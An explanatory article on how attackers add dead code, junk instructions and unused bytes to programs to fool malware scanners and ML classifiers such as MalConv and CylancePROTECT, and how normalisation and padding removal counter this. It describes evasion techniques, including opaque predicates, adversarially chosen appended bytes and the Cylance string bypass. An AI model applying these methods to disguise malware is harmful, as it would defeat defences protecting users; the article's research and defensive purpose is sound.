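# Dead code in adversarial programs: how it is injected, how preprocessing removes it, and what survives

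## What dead code is and how a program can be cleaned before it is judged

Dead code is code that can be removed without changing what a program does. Ordinary software contains a good deal of it. Programmers leave old functions behind when they rewrite something, and compilers, which translate source code into machine instructions, generate more in the process. Most compilers therefore include a step called dead-code elimination, which removes such code to make the program smaller and faster.

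Dead code also matters to security researchers because virus scanners and models that search for vulnerabilities often rely on static analysis, which examines a program without running it (dynamic analysis watches it run). Static analysis takes in everything in the file, whether or not it has any effect, so an attacker can change the verdict by adding code that does nothing. This is an evasion attack, which changes an input so that an already trained classifier misjudges it. The change is functionality-preserving if the program's intended behaviour stays the same.

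Real attackers routinely add such code. *Obfuscated Files or Information* (2025), an entry in a catalogue of attack techniques maintained by the American non-profit MITRE, lists 27 groups and malicious programs that have used "junk code", including the ransomware Maze and the spyware FinFisher. Some of this code has targets other than classifiers. FinFisher's is meant to confuse disassemblers, the tools analysts use to read machine code, and much of the rest just wastes analysts' time.

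The obvious defence is to clean the program before the classifier reads it. Preprocessing here means any automatic, non-learned change made to a program at that stage. Dead-code elimination is one example. Normalisation is broader, because it rewrites equivalent programs towards one common form, for instance by turning every `for` loop into a `while` loop as well as deleting dead code. Christodorescu, Kinder and colleagues built a normaliser that turns a disguised executable into a cleaner one (*Malware Normalization*, technical report, 2005). The output is still an ordinary program file, so any existing virus scanner can read it without modification.

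### From a program to a score

A classifier works on numbers, so a program must first be converted into numbers. *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues, 2019) describes the process with two functions. A feature mapping φ takes a program z and returns its features as a list of numbers, x = φ(z). A discriminant function then scores how well x fits each possible label, and the classifier outputs the label with the highest score. With only two labels, "malicious" and "benign", the classifier can instead compare a single score with a threshold.

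Classifiers use many kinds of features. Some take the raw bytes of the file. Others look for calls to the operating system or a library, and neural models of source code usually take tokens, the words and symbols of the program text. DREBIN, a detector of malicious Android apps that Pierazzi and colleagues attacked, records only whether each of a long list of components, such as permissions, web addresses and particular screens, is present in the app. It then adds up the learned weights of the components it finds, whether or not the app ever uses them.

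Adding code is safer for an attacker than deleting it. Removing a telling call from a malicious program may break the program, while adding a call that does nothing will not. Pierazzi and colleagues describe this as a typical constraint on attacks in the software domain, where an attacker may be able to add certain features but not remove them. The attacker also cannot compute the ideal features and convert them back into a program, because φ has no usable inverse, so the new features have to come from real code placed in a real file.

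### The kinds of dead code

That code can be dead in several ways, and the differences decide which cleaning step has a chance of removing it. Unreachable code is code that no run of the program ever executes. Here the function has already returned before the greeting:

```
return total;
print("hello");
```

An unused computation does run, but it produces a value that nothing later reads. The multiplication below costs a little time and changes nothing:

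```
area = width * height;
return width;
```

A semantic no-op is a sequence of instructions that runs and whose combined effect is nothing:

```
n = n + 7;
n = n - 7;
```

The two lines of that pair are dead only together, because deleting just one of them leaves `n` with the wrong value. Christodorescu and colleagues define a semantic no-op as a code sequence whose removal does not change what the program does, and they test for it by checking whether the sequence preserves the value of every variable. This test is stricter than it looks in machine code, because they count the processor's status registers as variables, and on common processors an addition overwrites some of these as a side effect. The pair above would then pass only a looser test, which they mention in a footnote, that requires a sequence to preserve live variables alone.

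Live code is everything else: code that runs and on which the program's behaviour depends.

```
tax = price * 0.2;
return price + tax;
```

Inert bytes are bytes in the program file that the program neither executes nor reads, such as a block of zeros after the end of the last section. They fall outside this scheme because they do not function as code. A classifier that reads raw bytes still takes them as input, but a compiler's dead-code elimination does not process them because it works on instructions and variables.

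Some sources use "dead code" only for code that never runs, and others use it for code that runs to no purpose. In the university lecture *Dead Code Elimination*, Pai (2025) uses the term for both useless operations and unreachable code, and MITRE uses "junk code" in much the same way. MITRE also separates junk code, which is meant to hide what the code does, from binary padding, which is meant to change the file's signature. The distinction is not always clear, because one of MITRE's examples of junk code comes from APT38, a North Korean group that put thousands of blank lines into scripts so that the malicious part lay below the visible window. Blank lines do not execute, and by the definitions used here they are inert bytes.

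### Reachability and liveness on one function

Dead-code elimination relies mainly on two analyses. One finds code that control can never reach, and the other finds values that the program will never read. The toy function below, whose call names are invented, contains both.

```
int summary(int n) {
1    int total = n * 5;
2    int spare = n + 9;
3    read_contacts();
4    if (0) {
5        show_clock(spare);
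6        show_date();
7        show_logo();
     }
8    return total;
}
```

Reachability analysis starts by drawing a control-flow graph, whose nodes are basic blocks, stretches of code that always run from top to bottom without a jump, and whose arrows show which block may follow which. This function has three blocks: lines 1 to 4, lines 5 to 7, and line 8. One arrow leads from the test on line 4 to the block of calls, which runs if the condition is true, and another skips that block and leads to line 8. The analysis marks the starting block, then follows the arrows out of each marked block and marks the blocks they lead to, until there are no new blocks to mark. As Sergey's *A General Framework for Dataflow Analysis* states, a compiler can delete any basic block that no path from the starting block reaches.

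This deletes nothing when run on the graph as drawn, because an arrow leads into lines 5 to 7 and the graph leaves out the values that decide which arrow a run will take. Pfenning and Platzer's *Lecture Notes on Liveness Analysis* gives the example of a program that sets x to 0 and then tests whether x is less than 0. The branch can never run, but the plain analysis still treats it as a possible path. The compiler can solve this by working out constant conditions first. In `if (0)` the condition is a literal zero, which C treats as false, so the compiler erases the arrow into the block. A second round of marking then doesn't reach lines 5 to 7, and the compiler deletes them along with the test.

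If the zero is stored in a variable, the compiler also needs constant propagation, which replaces the variable with its known value. This step is easy to block. *Lecture Notes on Dataflow Analysis*, by Pfenning and Platzer, shows a test on a variable `i` that the compiler can resolve as long as `i ← 0` is the only assignment that reaches it. If the test is in a loop that also increments `i`, the compiler can no longer simply replace `i` with 0, even though the test still has the same result every time.

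Liveness analysis runs in the opposite direction, from the end of the function to the beginning. A variable is live at some point if the rest of the run may still read the value it holds there. Two rules are enough to compute this. If a line reads a variable, the variable is live just before that line. If a variable is live just after a line and the line does not overwrite it, it is live just before the line too. On what remains of the function the rules give:

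| Line | Live just after | Live just before |
|---|---|---|
| 8: `return total` | nothing | `total` |
| 3: `read_contacts()` | `total` | `total` |
| 2: `spare = n + 9` | `total` | `n`, `total` |
| 1: `total = n * 5` | `n`, `total` | `n` |

Line 2 writes to `spare`, which is not live afterwards, so the assignment is an unused computation and the compiler can remove it. That leaves three working lines: the multiplication, the call to `read_contacts`, and the return.

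The order of the two analyses mattered. If liveness analysis had run first, it would have carried the read of `spare` on line 5 back to line 2 and kept the assignment there. Dead code can make other dead code look live, so compilers run such passes repeatedly and in combination. Loops also require repetition within a single analysis, because a backward jump can make a variable live at a line already processed. This repetition always ends, because a program with L lines and V variables has at most L × V facts of the form "this variable is live at this line", and each pass either adds at least one or is the last.

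Liveness alone also keeps too much code. Suppose a loop contains `z = z + 1` and nothing else reads `z`. Because that line reads `z`, `z` is live throughout the loop and the useless counter stays in the program. Pfenning and Platzer replace liveness here with neededness, which starts from the instructions that can have an effect: returning a value, writing to memory, choosing a branch, or anything that might raise an error. A variable is needed only if its value feeds into one of these, so the counter is removed. A division whose result is never read stays, because dividing by zero would stop the program and deleting the line would remove that behaviour.

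The compiler must likewise keep a call to `show_clock` unless it can analyze the function's body and establish that it has no visible effect. It could remove lines 5 to 7 only because control could not reach them.

How much dead code a tool removes depends on its settings. Pai tested GCC, a widely used compiler, on a function that adds up the numbers from 1 to N in a loop, ignores the sum, and returns the answer from a formula instead. With optimisation switched off, GCC kept the whole loop. At its lowest optimisation level it deleted the sum but left an empty loop counting to N, and one level higher it removed the loop too. None of the deletions described so far would remove the pair `n = n + 7; n = n - 7`, because each line's result is used by the next. Removing the pair takes a separate step that simplifies arithmetic.

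### What cleaning does to a verdict

Suppose a simple linear classifier scores the function. It adds 2 for each suspicious call, such as `read_contacts`, and subtracts 0.8 for each benign-looking call, on the assumption that clocks and logos are typical of benign apps. It flags the program if the total is above 0.

Without the `if (0)` block, the function scores +2 and the classifier flags it. With the block, the three display calls add 3 × −0.8 = −2.4, which lowers the total to −0.4, and the function passes. The function behaves the same in both versions because the calls never run. If dead-code elimination runs before the classifier, it removes the block, the total returns to +2, and the classifier flags the function again.

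Moving the three calls out of the `if (0)` block makes them run every time, so the compiler has to keep them. The score then stays at −0.4 after cleaning and the attack succeeds, but the app now shows a clock, a date and a logo that its author may not want.

### The ideal cleaner and why nobody can build it

Dead-code elimination undoes one kind of attack, but a defender would like preprocessing that undoes all of them. If the cleaner converted all programs with the same behaviour to the same standard form, the classifier would receive identical inputs for the original program and the attacked version, and would classify them the same way. No functionality-preserving attack could then work against any classifier, however badly trained.

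*Robust and Accurate Authorship Attribution via Program Normalization* (Wang, Alhanahnah and colleagues, 2020) describes how to clean programs for classifiers that guess who wrote a piece of source code. It starts from a fixed list of changes an attacker can make and links two programs whenever one change on the list turns one into the other. Programs connected by these links, directly or through other programs, form a cluster. A classifier resists the attacker on a cluster exactly when it gives every program in it the same label. Replacing each program with one fixed representative of its cluster, in both training and use, guarantees this.

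The guarantee comes with some loss of accuracy. Whenever a cluster contains programs that deserve different labels, the classifier must get some of them wrong. In the extreme case, a cleaner that turned every program into the same empty file would be perfectly robust but useless. Deleting junk code can also remove evidence that a program is malicious. MITRE suggests treating heavy padding with do-nothing instructions, or a file far too large for its function, as suspicious when other odd behaviour follows.

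Even for a fixed list of changes, finding the exact representative takes a lot of computation, because a cluster can grow exponentially with the number of changes. Wang and colleagues therefore used an approximation. Their tool applies simplifying rewrites, such as deleting unused variables and functions, until none applies. It handles 35 of the 42 options in the attack they defended against. One option they left out was renaming variables and functions, because undoing it could remove the signs of authorship that the classifier needs. The approximation still improved accuracy on attacked programs by more than 70% over undefended models. It also took less than 12 hours of extra training, compared with more than 20 days for adversarial training, the usual defence of training the classifier on attacked examples.

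That success is against a known list. Against every possible functionality-preserving change, expense is no longer the difficulty. An ideal cleaner that gave each behaviour its own standard form would decide whether any two programs are equivalent: clean both and compare the results. No algorithm can do that for all programs. The obstacle shows up in a two-line program, in which `p` stands for any program and `i` for any input to it:

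```
run(p, i);
print("done");
```

The second line is unreachable exactly when `p` runs forever on `i`. A tool that could always determine whether that line is dead could therefore determine whether any program halts. This is the halting problem, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm solves it in general. Rice's theorem extends the result to every property that depends only on a program's behaviour and holds for some programs but not for others.

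Rice's theorem also limits the classifier itself. If a classifier always finishes and always gives programs with the same behaviour the same verdict, its verdict is a decidable property of behaviour. By the theorem, any such property is trivial, so the classifier flags every program or none. Any useful static classifier, whatever preprocessing comes before it, will therefore treat some pair of equivalent programs differently. The theorem does not establish whether an attacker can find such a pair with reasonable effort.

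Real tools therefore delete only what they can prove dead. One well-known pass in LLVM, another major compiler, assumes that all instructions are dead until proven otherwise, according to the comment at the head of *ADCE.cpp*. It still keeps any instruction that might have an effect, along with whatever that instruction depends on. Assuming the rest are dead lets the pass catch useless loop computations like the counter above.

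Tools can fail to prove that code is dead even in ordinary programs. *Finding Missed Code Size Optimizations in Compilers using LLMs* (2025) reports five bugs in which compilers failed to recognise and remove dead code. In one, GCC could reduce a loop to a constant until the testers added two dead conditions. An older version of GCC could reduce the loop even with those conditions. So a cleaning step can get worse between releases, and added dead code can interfere with the analysis meant to remove it. Tools can also remove code that a program needs. Pai cites a GCC release that began deleting null pointer checks it treated as unnecessary. BIND, a widely used internet name server, needed some of those checks and crashed without them.

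A model can guess which code is dead without proving it. *DCE-LLM* (2025) uses a language model to find and remove dead code, and reports detecting complex unreachable code that compilers and programming editors miss. Because this remover is learned, it is not preprocessing in the sense used here, and an attacker may be able to mislead it too.

According to a common rule of thumb, adversarial code must execute to survive cleaning, because cleaning removes code that never runs. The three calls in the toy example fit this rule, but line 2 ran every time and elimination still deleted it. We should also expect some code that never runs to survive, such as inert bytes that no compiler pass examines, or a block behind an opaque predicate, a condition whose outcome its author knows but an analysis cannot easily determine. Many classifiers also receive programs that have not been cleaned. How much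 these exceptions matter depends on what attackers and defenders actually do, and the eight cases that follow test the rule against the code attackers add and the tools defenders run.

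## Junk instructions in mutating viruses and the tools that removed them

Early virus scanners recognised a virus by its signature, a sequence of bytes that occurs in the virus and rarely anywhere else. This method is fast and raises few false alarms, but it works only if every copy of the virus contains the same bytes. In the 1990s virus writers began producing viruses that changed from copy to copy. A polymorphic virus encrypts its main body with a new key for each infection and also varies the short decryption routine, which has to stay unencrypted. A metamorphic virus rewrites its own code at each infection, for instance by reordering instructions or replacing them with equivalent ones.

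Mutating viruses also insert junk instructions. The simplest is the no-op, a one-byte instruction that does nothing on an Intel processor. If a scanner searches for the byte sequence A B C D, a virus can insert a no-op after B to change its code to A B 90 C D (90 is the code for a no-op), and the search fails. Scanner makers responded with patterns that allow any number of no-ops between instructions. Most scanners could use such patterns by the time Christodorescu and Jha published *Static Analysis of Executables to Detect Malicious Patterns* in 2003.

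A pattern like that catches only the literal no-op. A virus can instead use a semantic no-op, such as adding 1 to a register, one of the processor's small storage cells, and subtracting it again a few instructions later. It can also copy the value into memory and undo the change there, which is harder to follow. Christodorescu and Jha quote the documentation of RPME, a tool for scrambling viruses, in which the developer dismisses this extra effort, expecting a well-written detector to treat complex junk instructions no differently from a plain no-op.

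### How scanners coped

Christodorescu and Jha tested three virus scanners on sale in 2003 (Norton, McAfee and Command) on four known viruses, including Chernobyl. All three scanners detected all four viruses in their original form. The researchers then added no-ops and shuffled the code, with jumps to preserve the order of execution, and no scanner detected any of the altered viruses. Norton missed Chernobyl after the no-ops alone. In the other eleven combinations of scanner and virus, the evasion used both changes together, so the test gives little idea of how much the no-ops contributed.

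In *Testing Malware Detectors*, Christodorescu and Jha (2004) ran a larger test that measured each kind of change separately. They generated between 31 and 5,592 variants of each of eight malicious Visual Basic programs. The junk they inserted consisted of random assignments and branches whose conditions used only junk variables. Norton, McAfee and Sophos all missed some variants with junk, but reordering the code or encoding it as hexadecimal text caused far more misses than inserting junk or renaming variables. Reordering should have been easy to handle, since a tool only has to follow the jumps. The researchers concluded that the scanners wrongly treated instructions as running in the order they appear in the file.

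They also worked out which parts of each virus the scanners matched, by hiding different parts and seeing when detection stopped. Sophos appeared to use the entire text of three viruses as their signatures, and it missed every altered variant of them. McAfee matched about a quarter of the Melissa virus and missed only 5% of its variants. But a short signature did not guarantee detection, since Norton matched a single statement in a virus called Lucky2 and still missed 85% of the variants.

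While the researchers were editing the paper, one author's antivirus program quarantined the manuscript because it now contained a table of virus signatures. The program had matched the text without checking whether any of it could run.

### Matching behaviour and skipping the rest

The 2003 study included a prototype called SAFE, which disassembles a program, builds its control-flow graph and labels the instructions with what they do. It then looks for a path through the graph that fits a description of the virus, instead of matching bytes. The description uses placeholders for registers, so swapping registers doesn't affect the match, and SAFE skips instructions it has labelled irrelevant. To decide whether a stretch of code is dead, it checks that every live variable has the same value at the end as at the start, which is the looser of the two tests for a semantic no-op.

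SAFE detected all ten versions of each of the four viruses and raised no false alarms on four ordinary programs, but it was slow. Excluding disassembly, it took about 18 seconds to check Minesweeper for the Chernobyl virus and 16 minutes to check Apple's QuickTime player, a file of about one megabyte.

Christodorescu, Jha and three other researchers took the idea further in 2005 with semantics-aware malware detection. Their detector compares a program with a template, a short description of a behaviour in which both registers and constants are placeholders. A harmless template might read:

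```
a = input
b = a + K
send(b)
```

The following program fits it, with `r1` in the role of `a`, `r3` as `b` and 40 as `K`:

```
r1 = input
r2 = 5
r3 = r1 + 40
r2 = r2 * 2
send(r3)
```

The detector can skip both lines that change `r2`, because they don't affect the values the template uses. If an inserted line changed `r1`, the detector would have to confirm that another line restored its value before the addition.

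The detector would still skip both lines if the program printed `r2` later, even though they would then be live and dead-code elimination would keep them. Template matching therefore still works after some additions of live code, which no cleaning step can delete. But someone has to write a template for each behaviour, and the user has to replace the scanner.

### Cleaning the program before the scan

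In the same year, Christodorescu, Kinder and colleagues built a normaliser that does not require replacing the scanner. They argued that semantics-based detectors faced "an uphill battle" in deployment because so many computers already ran conventional ones. The normaliser undoes three kinds of disguise: reordered code, junk instructions and packing.

Reordered code contains jumps that serve only to restore the original sequence. If a program reaches an instruction only through jumps, the normaliser can replace one of those jumps with the instruction. Repeating this puts the code back in sequence.

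Packing means compressing or encrypting a program and attaching a routine that restores it in memory when it runs. The normaliser runs the packed program in an emulator, a simulated computer, and records everything the program writes to memory. When the program tries to execute something it has just written, the normaliser stops it and saves the restored code. One run is enough, because the routine has to produce the same working program every time.

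Removing the junk takes more work. The normaliser first lists the fragments of the control-flow graph that have a single entry and a single exit, since it can cut these out cleanly. It then checks whether each fragment is a semantic no-op under the stricter test. *Software Transformations to Improve Malware Detection*, a fuller account of the tool by Christodorescu, Jha and colleagues, describes four tests, which range from the least to the most computationally demanding.

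A pattern matcher begins by recognising sequences already known to be semantic no-ops. The normaliser then executes the remaining fragments from a random starting state. A different state at the end proves that the fragment is not a no-op, while an unchanged state proves nothing. Take this pair, with `n` an unsigned 32-bit number:

```
n = n * 2;
n = n / 2;
```

Doubling a value and then halving it fails to restore half of all possible values, because they overflow when doubled. One run on a random value therefore has an even chance of showing that this seemingly harmless sequence changes the result.

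Fragments that pass go to a theorem prover. For the pair `n = n + 7; n = n - 7`, the normaliser gives each successive value its own name, so that n₁ = n₀ + 7 and n₂ = n₁ − 7. It then checks whether any n₀ makes n₂ differ from n₀. None does, so the pair is a semantic no-op and the normaliser deletes it. The prover cannot handle loops, so the last test unrolls a loop to a limited depth and runs the same check on the result. If no test yields a proof, the code stays, so junk that contains a complicated loop may survive.

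Sometimes there is more than one way to remove the junk. Suppose a virus contains only the first of these lines, and a mutation adds the other three:

```
n = n + 1;
n = n - 1;
n = n + 2;
n = n - 1;
```

The first two lines cancel out, and so do the last three. Deleting the first two leaves a different program from deleting the last three, although both programs add 1 to `n`. The normaliser always chooses the largest fragment to delete, so here it recovers the original line. In other cases its output may differ from the original virus, so the scanner's makers have to take their signatures from cleaned samples, which is the only change the method requires.

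### Detection before and after

The 2005 report tested junk removal on variants of a single virus, Beagle.Y. With junk inserted throughout 90% of the code, McAfee detected 17.1% of the variants and Sophos 4.4%. After normalisation, both detected all of them. Norton and ClamAV detected every variant even before normalisation, because their signatures for Beagle.Y matched its data, which junk instructions don't change.

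The later study used ten viruses and 570 variants, with junk that ranged from plain no-ops to sequences that used arithmetic and the stack, an area of memory for temporary values. Christodorescu and colleagues measured these detection rates before cleaning:

| Share of code with junk | McAfee | Sophos | Norton | ClamAV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 62.5% | 35% | 80% | 90% |
| 50% | 45% | 22% | 78.5% | 78% |
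| 90% | 25% | 7.5% | 69% | 76.5% |

After cleaning, all twelve figures rose to 100%. The result was the same for 712 variants with reordered code. Packing was harder to undo. On 90 packed variants, the scanners' detection rates rose from 28.9–60% to 75.6–94.4%. Some scanners also checked a program's start address, which unpacking could change, and ClamAV lacked signatures for some of the unpacked viruses.

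These results are strong evidence that cleaning can remove code even if it runs every time. They are weaker evidence about viruses in circulation, because the researchers generated the variants themselves, although they modelled the changes on real virus tools. They also tested detection only on viruses, so they did not measure how often a scanner would raise a false alarm on a cleaned ordinary program. The prototype was not ready to be a product. Its disassembler made mistakes, so a person had to help put the cleaned program back together, and junk removal took much longer than the other steps because the tool had to test every candidate fragment.

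Bruschi, Martignoni and Monga reached a similar design in *Using Code Normalization for Fighting Self-Mutating Malware*. They built their own prototype and described its results as "quite encouraging".

### Conditions and constants that hide their values

All three parts of the normaliser rely on knowing where control can go next. An attacker can add a branch that never runs but that the tool cannot rule out. In their 2005 report, Christodorescu and colleagues acknowledged that such unreachable code could defeat the reordering step. That step deletes a jump when the program can reach the jump's target only by jumping. If an unreachable block sits just before the target, control appears to run straight on from the block into it, so the tool leaves the junk jump in place.

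The usual way to build such a branch is an opaque predicate. Christian Collberg, Clark Thomborson and Douglas Low proposed them in 1997 and 1998 as part of their work on obfuscation, which makes software harder to reverse-engineer and so helps protect its owner's trade secrets. As Christodorescu and Jha summarise that work, it rates an obfuscation by how much it confuses a human reader, how well it resists an automatic tool and how much it slows the program down. Here is a simple opaque predicate:

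```
if (n * (n + 1) % 2 == 1) {
    show_clock();
}
```

One of any two consecutive whole numbers is even, so their product is even and the clock never appears. Constant propagation cannot resolve this condition because `n` may have any value, so the block stays in the control-flow graph and dead-code elimination keeps it. Software owners have used the same property legitimately to store a watermark, a hidden mark of ownership, in code that never runs. They put an opaque predicate in front of that code so that an optimiser does not delete it.

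The normaliser could not handle opaque predicates. In the later study, Christodorescu and colleagues left them to future work, arguing that real obfuscation tools did not yet use them.

Moser, Kruegel and Kirda (2007), in *Limits of Static Analysis for Malware Detection*, examined how semantics-based detectors would fare against an attacker who knew how they worked. Their main technique was the opaque constant, a fixed number that the program computes in a way that hides its value from static analysis. This hinders analysis more than an opaque predicate does. If the hidden number is the destination of a jump, the analysis cannot determine where control goes next. If it is a memory address, the analysis must assume that a write to it could change almost any variable and that a read from it could use almost any value. Liveness analysis then has to treat nearly everything in memory as live.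 The researchers used this method to evade a semantics-aware detector.

They also used a logic problem called 3-SAT to argue that the difficulty is fundamental. A 3-SAT formula is a list of conditions, each of which offers three alternatives, such as "a is true, or b is true, or c is false". The problem is to decide whether any choice of true and false values meets all the conditions at once. An attacker can pick a formula that no choice satisfies. The program then fills in the variables with arbitrary values, evaluates the formula and stores the answer as a bit, which is always 0. Several such bits make up a constant. An analysis that could always tell whether such a bit is fixed could also solve every 3-SAT problem. 3-SAT is NP-complete, which means that a fast method for all cases would also give fast methods for a huge class of other hard problems, and nobody has found one.

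That argument concerns the worst case. Modern solvers settle many individual formulas quickly, so the attacker needs one that is known to have no solution but is still too hard for the defender's solver. The argument also applies only to static analysis, which examines the whole program but has to work out values such as the constant without running it. Anyone who runs the program can read the constant from memory once the program has computed it, but observes only the parts of the program that happen to run.

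### Finding branches that no run can take

Defenders can attack opaque predicates with symbolic execution, which runs a program on symbols instead of actual numbers. At each branch, the tool records the condition for taking it, and a solver looks for an input that satisfies that condition. In the clock example, the solver needs a value of `n` that makes n(n + 1) odd. No value works, because `n` is even if its last binary digit is 0, and `n + 1` is even if that digit is 1. The tool can therefore mark the branch as dead and let ordinary dead-code elimination delete the block.

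Following every path from the start of a program soon becomes impractical, because each branch can double the number of paths and each loop can add many more. A tool can save work by starting at a suspicious condition and analysing backwards over a limited number of instructions, but the limit makes it miss some opaque predicates. Suppose the program sets `k` to 4 in one function and tests `k > 10` much later in another. If the tool stops before it reaches the assignment, it has to allow for any value of `k`, so it treats both branches as possible and keeps the dead code.

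Deleting live code is a more dangerous mistake than leaving junk in place. A tool that overlooks one of the routes into a piece of code may conclude that a condition never holds, when it does hold on the missed route, and so delete a live branch. This can easily happen in obfuscated programs, where a jump may go to an address computed at run time. A solver can also run out of time, which opaque constants built from 3-SAT are designed to cause. A cautious tool will then keep the branch.

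Running a program cannot prove that a branch is dead. The Chernobyl virus activated its destructive code on a particular date, and several versions differed mainly in that date. If a tool ran one of them on any other day, it would record a condition that was always false, like an opaque predicate. Deleting the branch would then remove the most harmful part of the virus before the scanner could analyze it. Repeated runs can suggest which conditions to examine, but the tool still needs to prove that a branch can never run before deleting it.

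One way to manage these errors is to let an analyst make the final decision. In *Seeing through obfuscation*, Rinsma developed an interactive method for detecting and removing opaque predicates and tried it on programs obfuscated with Tigress and OLLVM, two tools that can insert such predicates automatically.

*DCE-LLM*, a dead-code remover from 2025, uses a language model to predict which code is dead but does not prove it. If it wrongly labels a date check like Chernobyl's as dead, the cleaned program will again lack the payload. It would be safer to have the model suggest conditions that look opaque and a solver check each one. The solver would then have fewer conditions to check, although it could still run out of time or memory on a constant built from a hard enough formula.

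### Junk code in current malware

Junk insertion has outlasted the scanners it was meant to defeat. MITRE gave it a separate catalogue entry only in March 2025 and revised the entry in May 2026. The entry's examples include XTunnel and ZeroT. A 2015 version of XTunnel added junk code, probably to get past security products. ZeroT places dummy calls to the operating system between its real instructions. Dummy calls are harder to remove than arithmetic that cancels out, because a tool has to know what each call does before deleting it.

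In other malware, junk is harder to separate from live code. The ransomware Maze contains large blocks of junk, but some of them include components that decrypt text the program needs later. A tool that deleted such a block because most of it was useless would break the program. Variants of StrelaStealer contain an excessive number of mathematical functions. These calculations may not affect the program's results, but they enlarge the file and slow it down, so an automated system that runs suspicious files for a limited time may stop before anything malicious happens.

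MITRE advises detecting such files by their behaviour instead of relying on static analysis. Many static detectors now use machine learning in place of hand-written signatures, and random changes are less effective against them. *Malware Makeover* (Lucas, Sharif and colleagues, 2021) found that traditional obfuscation, applied without guidance, did not fool neural networks that read a program's raw bytes, and that an attacker had to choose the changes according to how the network responded.

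## Bytes added to Windows programs that never run

The best-known network that reads raw bytes is MalConv, which Edward Raff and colleagues introduced in 2017. It takes in a Windows program as a sequence of up to about two million bytes and learns from labelled examples which patterns indicate malware, without hand-written signatures or hand-picked features. The input doesn't mark which bytes the program uses, so an attacker can try to change the classification by adding bytes the program doesn't use.

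A Windows program file has room for extra bytes at its end and in the gaps between its sections. The file begins with a header and a table of sections, followed by the sections themselves. Usually one section holds the instructions, and others hold constants, text and the list of library functions the program needs. Bytes can go at the end because Windows ignores anything after the last section when it loads the program. The gaps exist because a section often takes up more space in the file than its contents need.

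### How unused bytes change the score

MalConv first replaces each byte with eight numbers from a lookup table learned in training. It then applies a set of filters to consecutive 500-byte windows, and each filter responds to a certain kind of pattern. For each filter, the network keeps only the strongest response anywhere in the file, a step called max-pooling. The last layers turn these strongest responses into a probability that the file is malicious.

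Max-pooling keeps each filter's strongest response and discards its position. Suppose one filter responds to text typical of harmless software, and its strongest response in a virus is 0.2. If an attacker appends bytes that produce a response of 0.9, the maximum rises to 0.9, just as it would if the text belonged to the program. The malicious code is still in the file, but the last layers now combine its signal with much stronger signs of harmless software. Kreuk, Barak and colleagues (2018), in *Deceiving End-to-End Deep Learning Malware Detectors using Adversarial Examples*, plotted the filters' average response along one file and found that the peak had moved to the added bytes.

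Their attack and a similar one in *Adversarial Malware Binaries* (Kolosnjaji, Demontis and colleagues, also 2018) assume that the attacker has a full copy of the network. The attacker can then calculate how a small change in the eight numbers that represent each added byte would affect the score. Only 256 byte values exist, so the attack picks one whose numbers come close to making the desired change, and repeats this until the verdict changes.

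Kolosnjaji and colleagues appended up to 10,000 bytes, less than 1% of what their version of MalConv reads, to each of 200 malicious files, and 60% of the files evaded detection. Random bytes had little effect. The successful additions consisted mostly of a few byte values repeated many times. The score was far more sensitive to bytes near the start of the file than to those at the end, but changes near the start are more likely to break the program.

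Kreuk and colleagues added only 500 to 999 bytes and evaded detection about 99% of the time. When they moved the added bytes from the end of a file to a gap between sections, every file still evaded detection, as expected with max-pooling. Bytes made for one file also worked in another 75% of the time. They found no difference in the programs' behaviour before and after the change.

Both teams trained their networks on fairly small collections of files. The second study took its 7,150 harmless files from a fresh Windows installation with some common software and its malicious files from nine malware families, so its network may have learned superficial differences between the two groups. *Exploring Adversarial Examples in Malware Detection* (2018) reports that attacks on models trained with little data do not always work against more robust models.

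Training on more data did not stop the attack, though. Lucas and colleagues trained MalConv and a similar network on about 220,000 programs and also tested a third network that other researchers had trained. When Kreuk's attack could add 5% to the size of each file, it succeeded in 98 to 100% of cases. For the largest files in the test, 5% is about 25 kilobytes, compared with less than one kilobyte in the original study. Better training may therefore increase the number of bytes the attack needs.

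### The Cylance bypass

Appended bytes can also work against networks that do not read raw bytes, and they do not always have to be carefully calculated. CylancePROTECT, an antivirus product owned by BlackBerry, extracts about 7,000 features from a program before its network scores them. Many of these features depend on strings, which are readable text in the file. In July 2019 the security company Skylight Cyber announced that it had found a strong bias in the product's model towards one online game. Its researchers appended strings from the game to malicious files, which still ran as before.

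Skylight Cyber's *Cylance, I Kill You!* (2019) describes how added bytes changed the score that Cylance's product gives a file, which runs from −1000 for the most malicious files to +1000 for the most harmless. A slightly altered copy of Mimikatz, a tool for stealing passwords, went from −852 to 999. The method worked on all ten of the most common malicious programs of May 2019. In a larger test of 384 malicious files, the product accepted 88.54% as harmless.

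Skylight Cyber published its findings without giving the company time to prepare a fix, though it held back some details, SecurityWeek reported. BlackBerry (2019) replied that the method was "not a universal bypass", because it defeated only one of the product's anti-malware components and only in some circumstances. In the company's own tests, the bypass worked 50% of the time, according to *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (2019), a notice from the CERT Coordination Center, an American centre that tracks software flaws. That is well below Skylight Cyber's figure, but attackers who can disguise half of their files by appending text have little reason to rewrite any of them.

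BlackBerry added tampering checks to the product's feature extractor, trained the model to detect when some features carried too much weight, and removed the features that were easiest to manipulate. The fix began reaching connected customers on 21 July, three days after the disclosure.

BlackBerry's *Bypass Remediation Independently Validated* (2019) announced that SE Labs, a testing company, had tried the original technique and others on the updated product, which detected every altered file. BlackBerry had requested the test, and its announcement doesn't say how many files were used. On 7 September Skylight Cyber reported that the bypass still worked on the home edition, and said it had been unable to check the business edition. The CERT Coordination Center expected the fix to block the published strings, but thought the remaining features almost certainly still allowed similar attacks.

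### Cutting and zeroing the added bytes

Appended bytes are easy to find, as Kolosnjaji and colleagues acknowledged, because the section table shows where the program should end. A cleaning tool can cut off everything after that point and fill the gaps between sections with zeros. Abusnaina, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Burning the Adversarial Bridges*, tested both steps on several models and on five commercial engines, which they did not identify individually. They padded malware with bytes copied from Windows system files and measured how much of it each detector caught. The thresholds for the three models in the table allow false alarms on 1% of harmless programs:

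| Detector | Original malware | Padded | Padded, then cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model using EMBER, a standard set of over 2,000 features | 54.5% | 2.4% | 50.6% |
| Model that treats the file as an image | 52.2% | 0.8% | 49.4% |
| MalConv | 46.9% | 47.9% | 49.4% |
| Commercial engine 2 | 89.3% | 75.7% | 84.6% |
| Commercial engine 5 | 82.2% | 69.2% | 90.2% |

The detection rates are low even without an attack, partly because the researchers removed near-duplicates and tested the models on newer malware than the models were trained on. The padding did not affect MalConv, which fits the earlier finding that only carefully chosen bytes mislead it.

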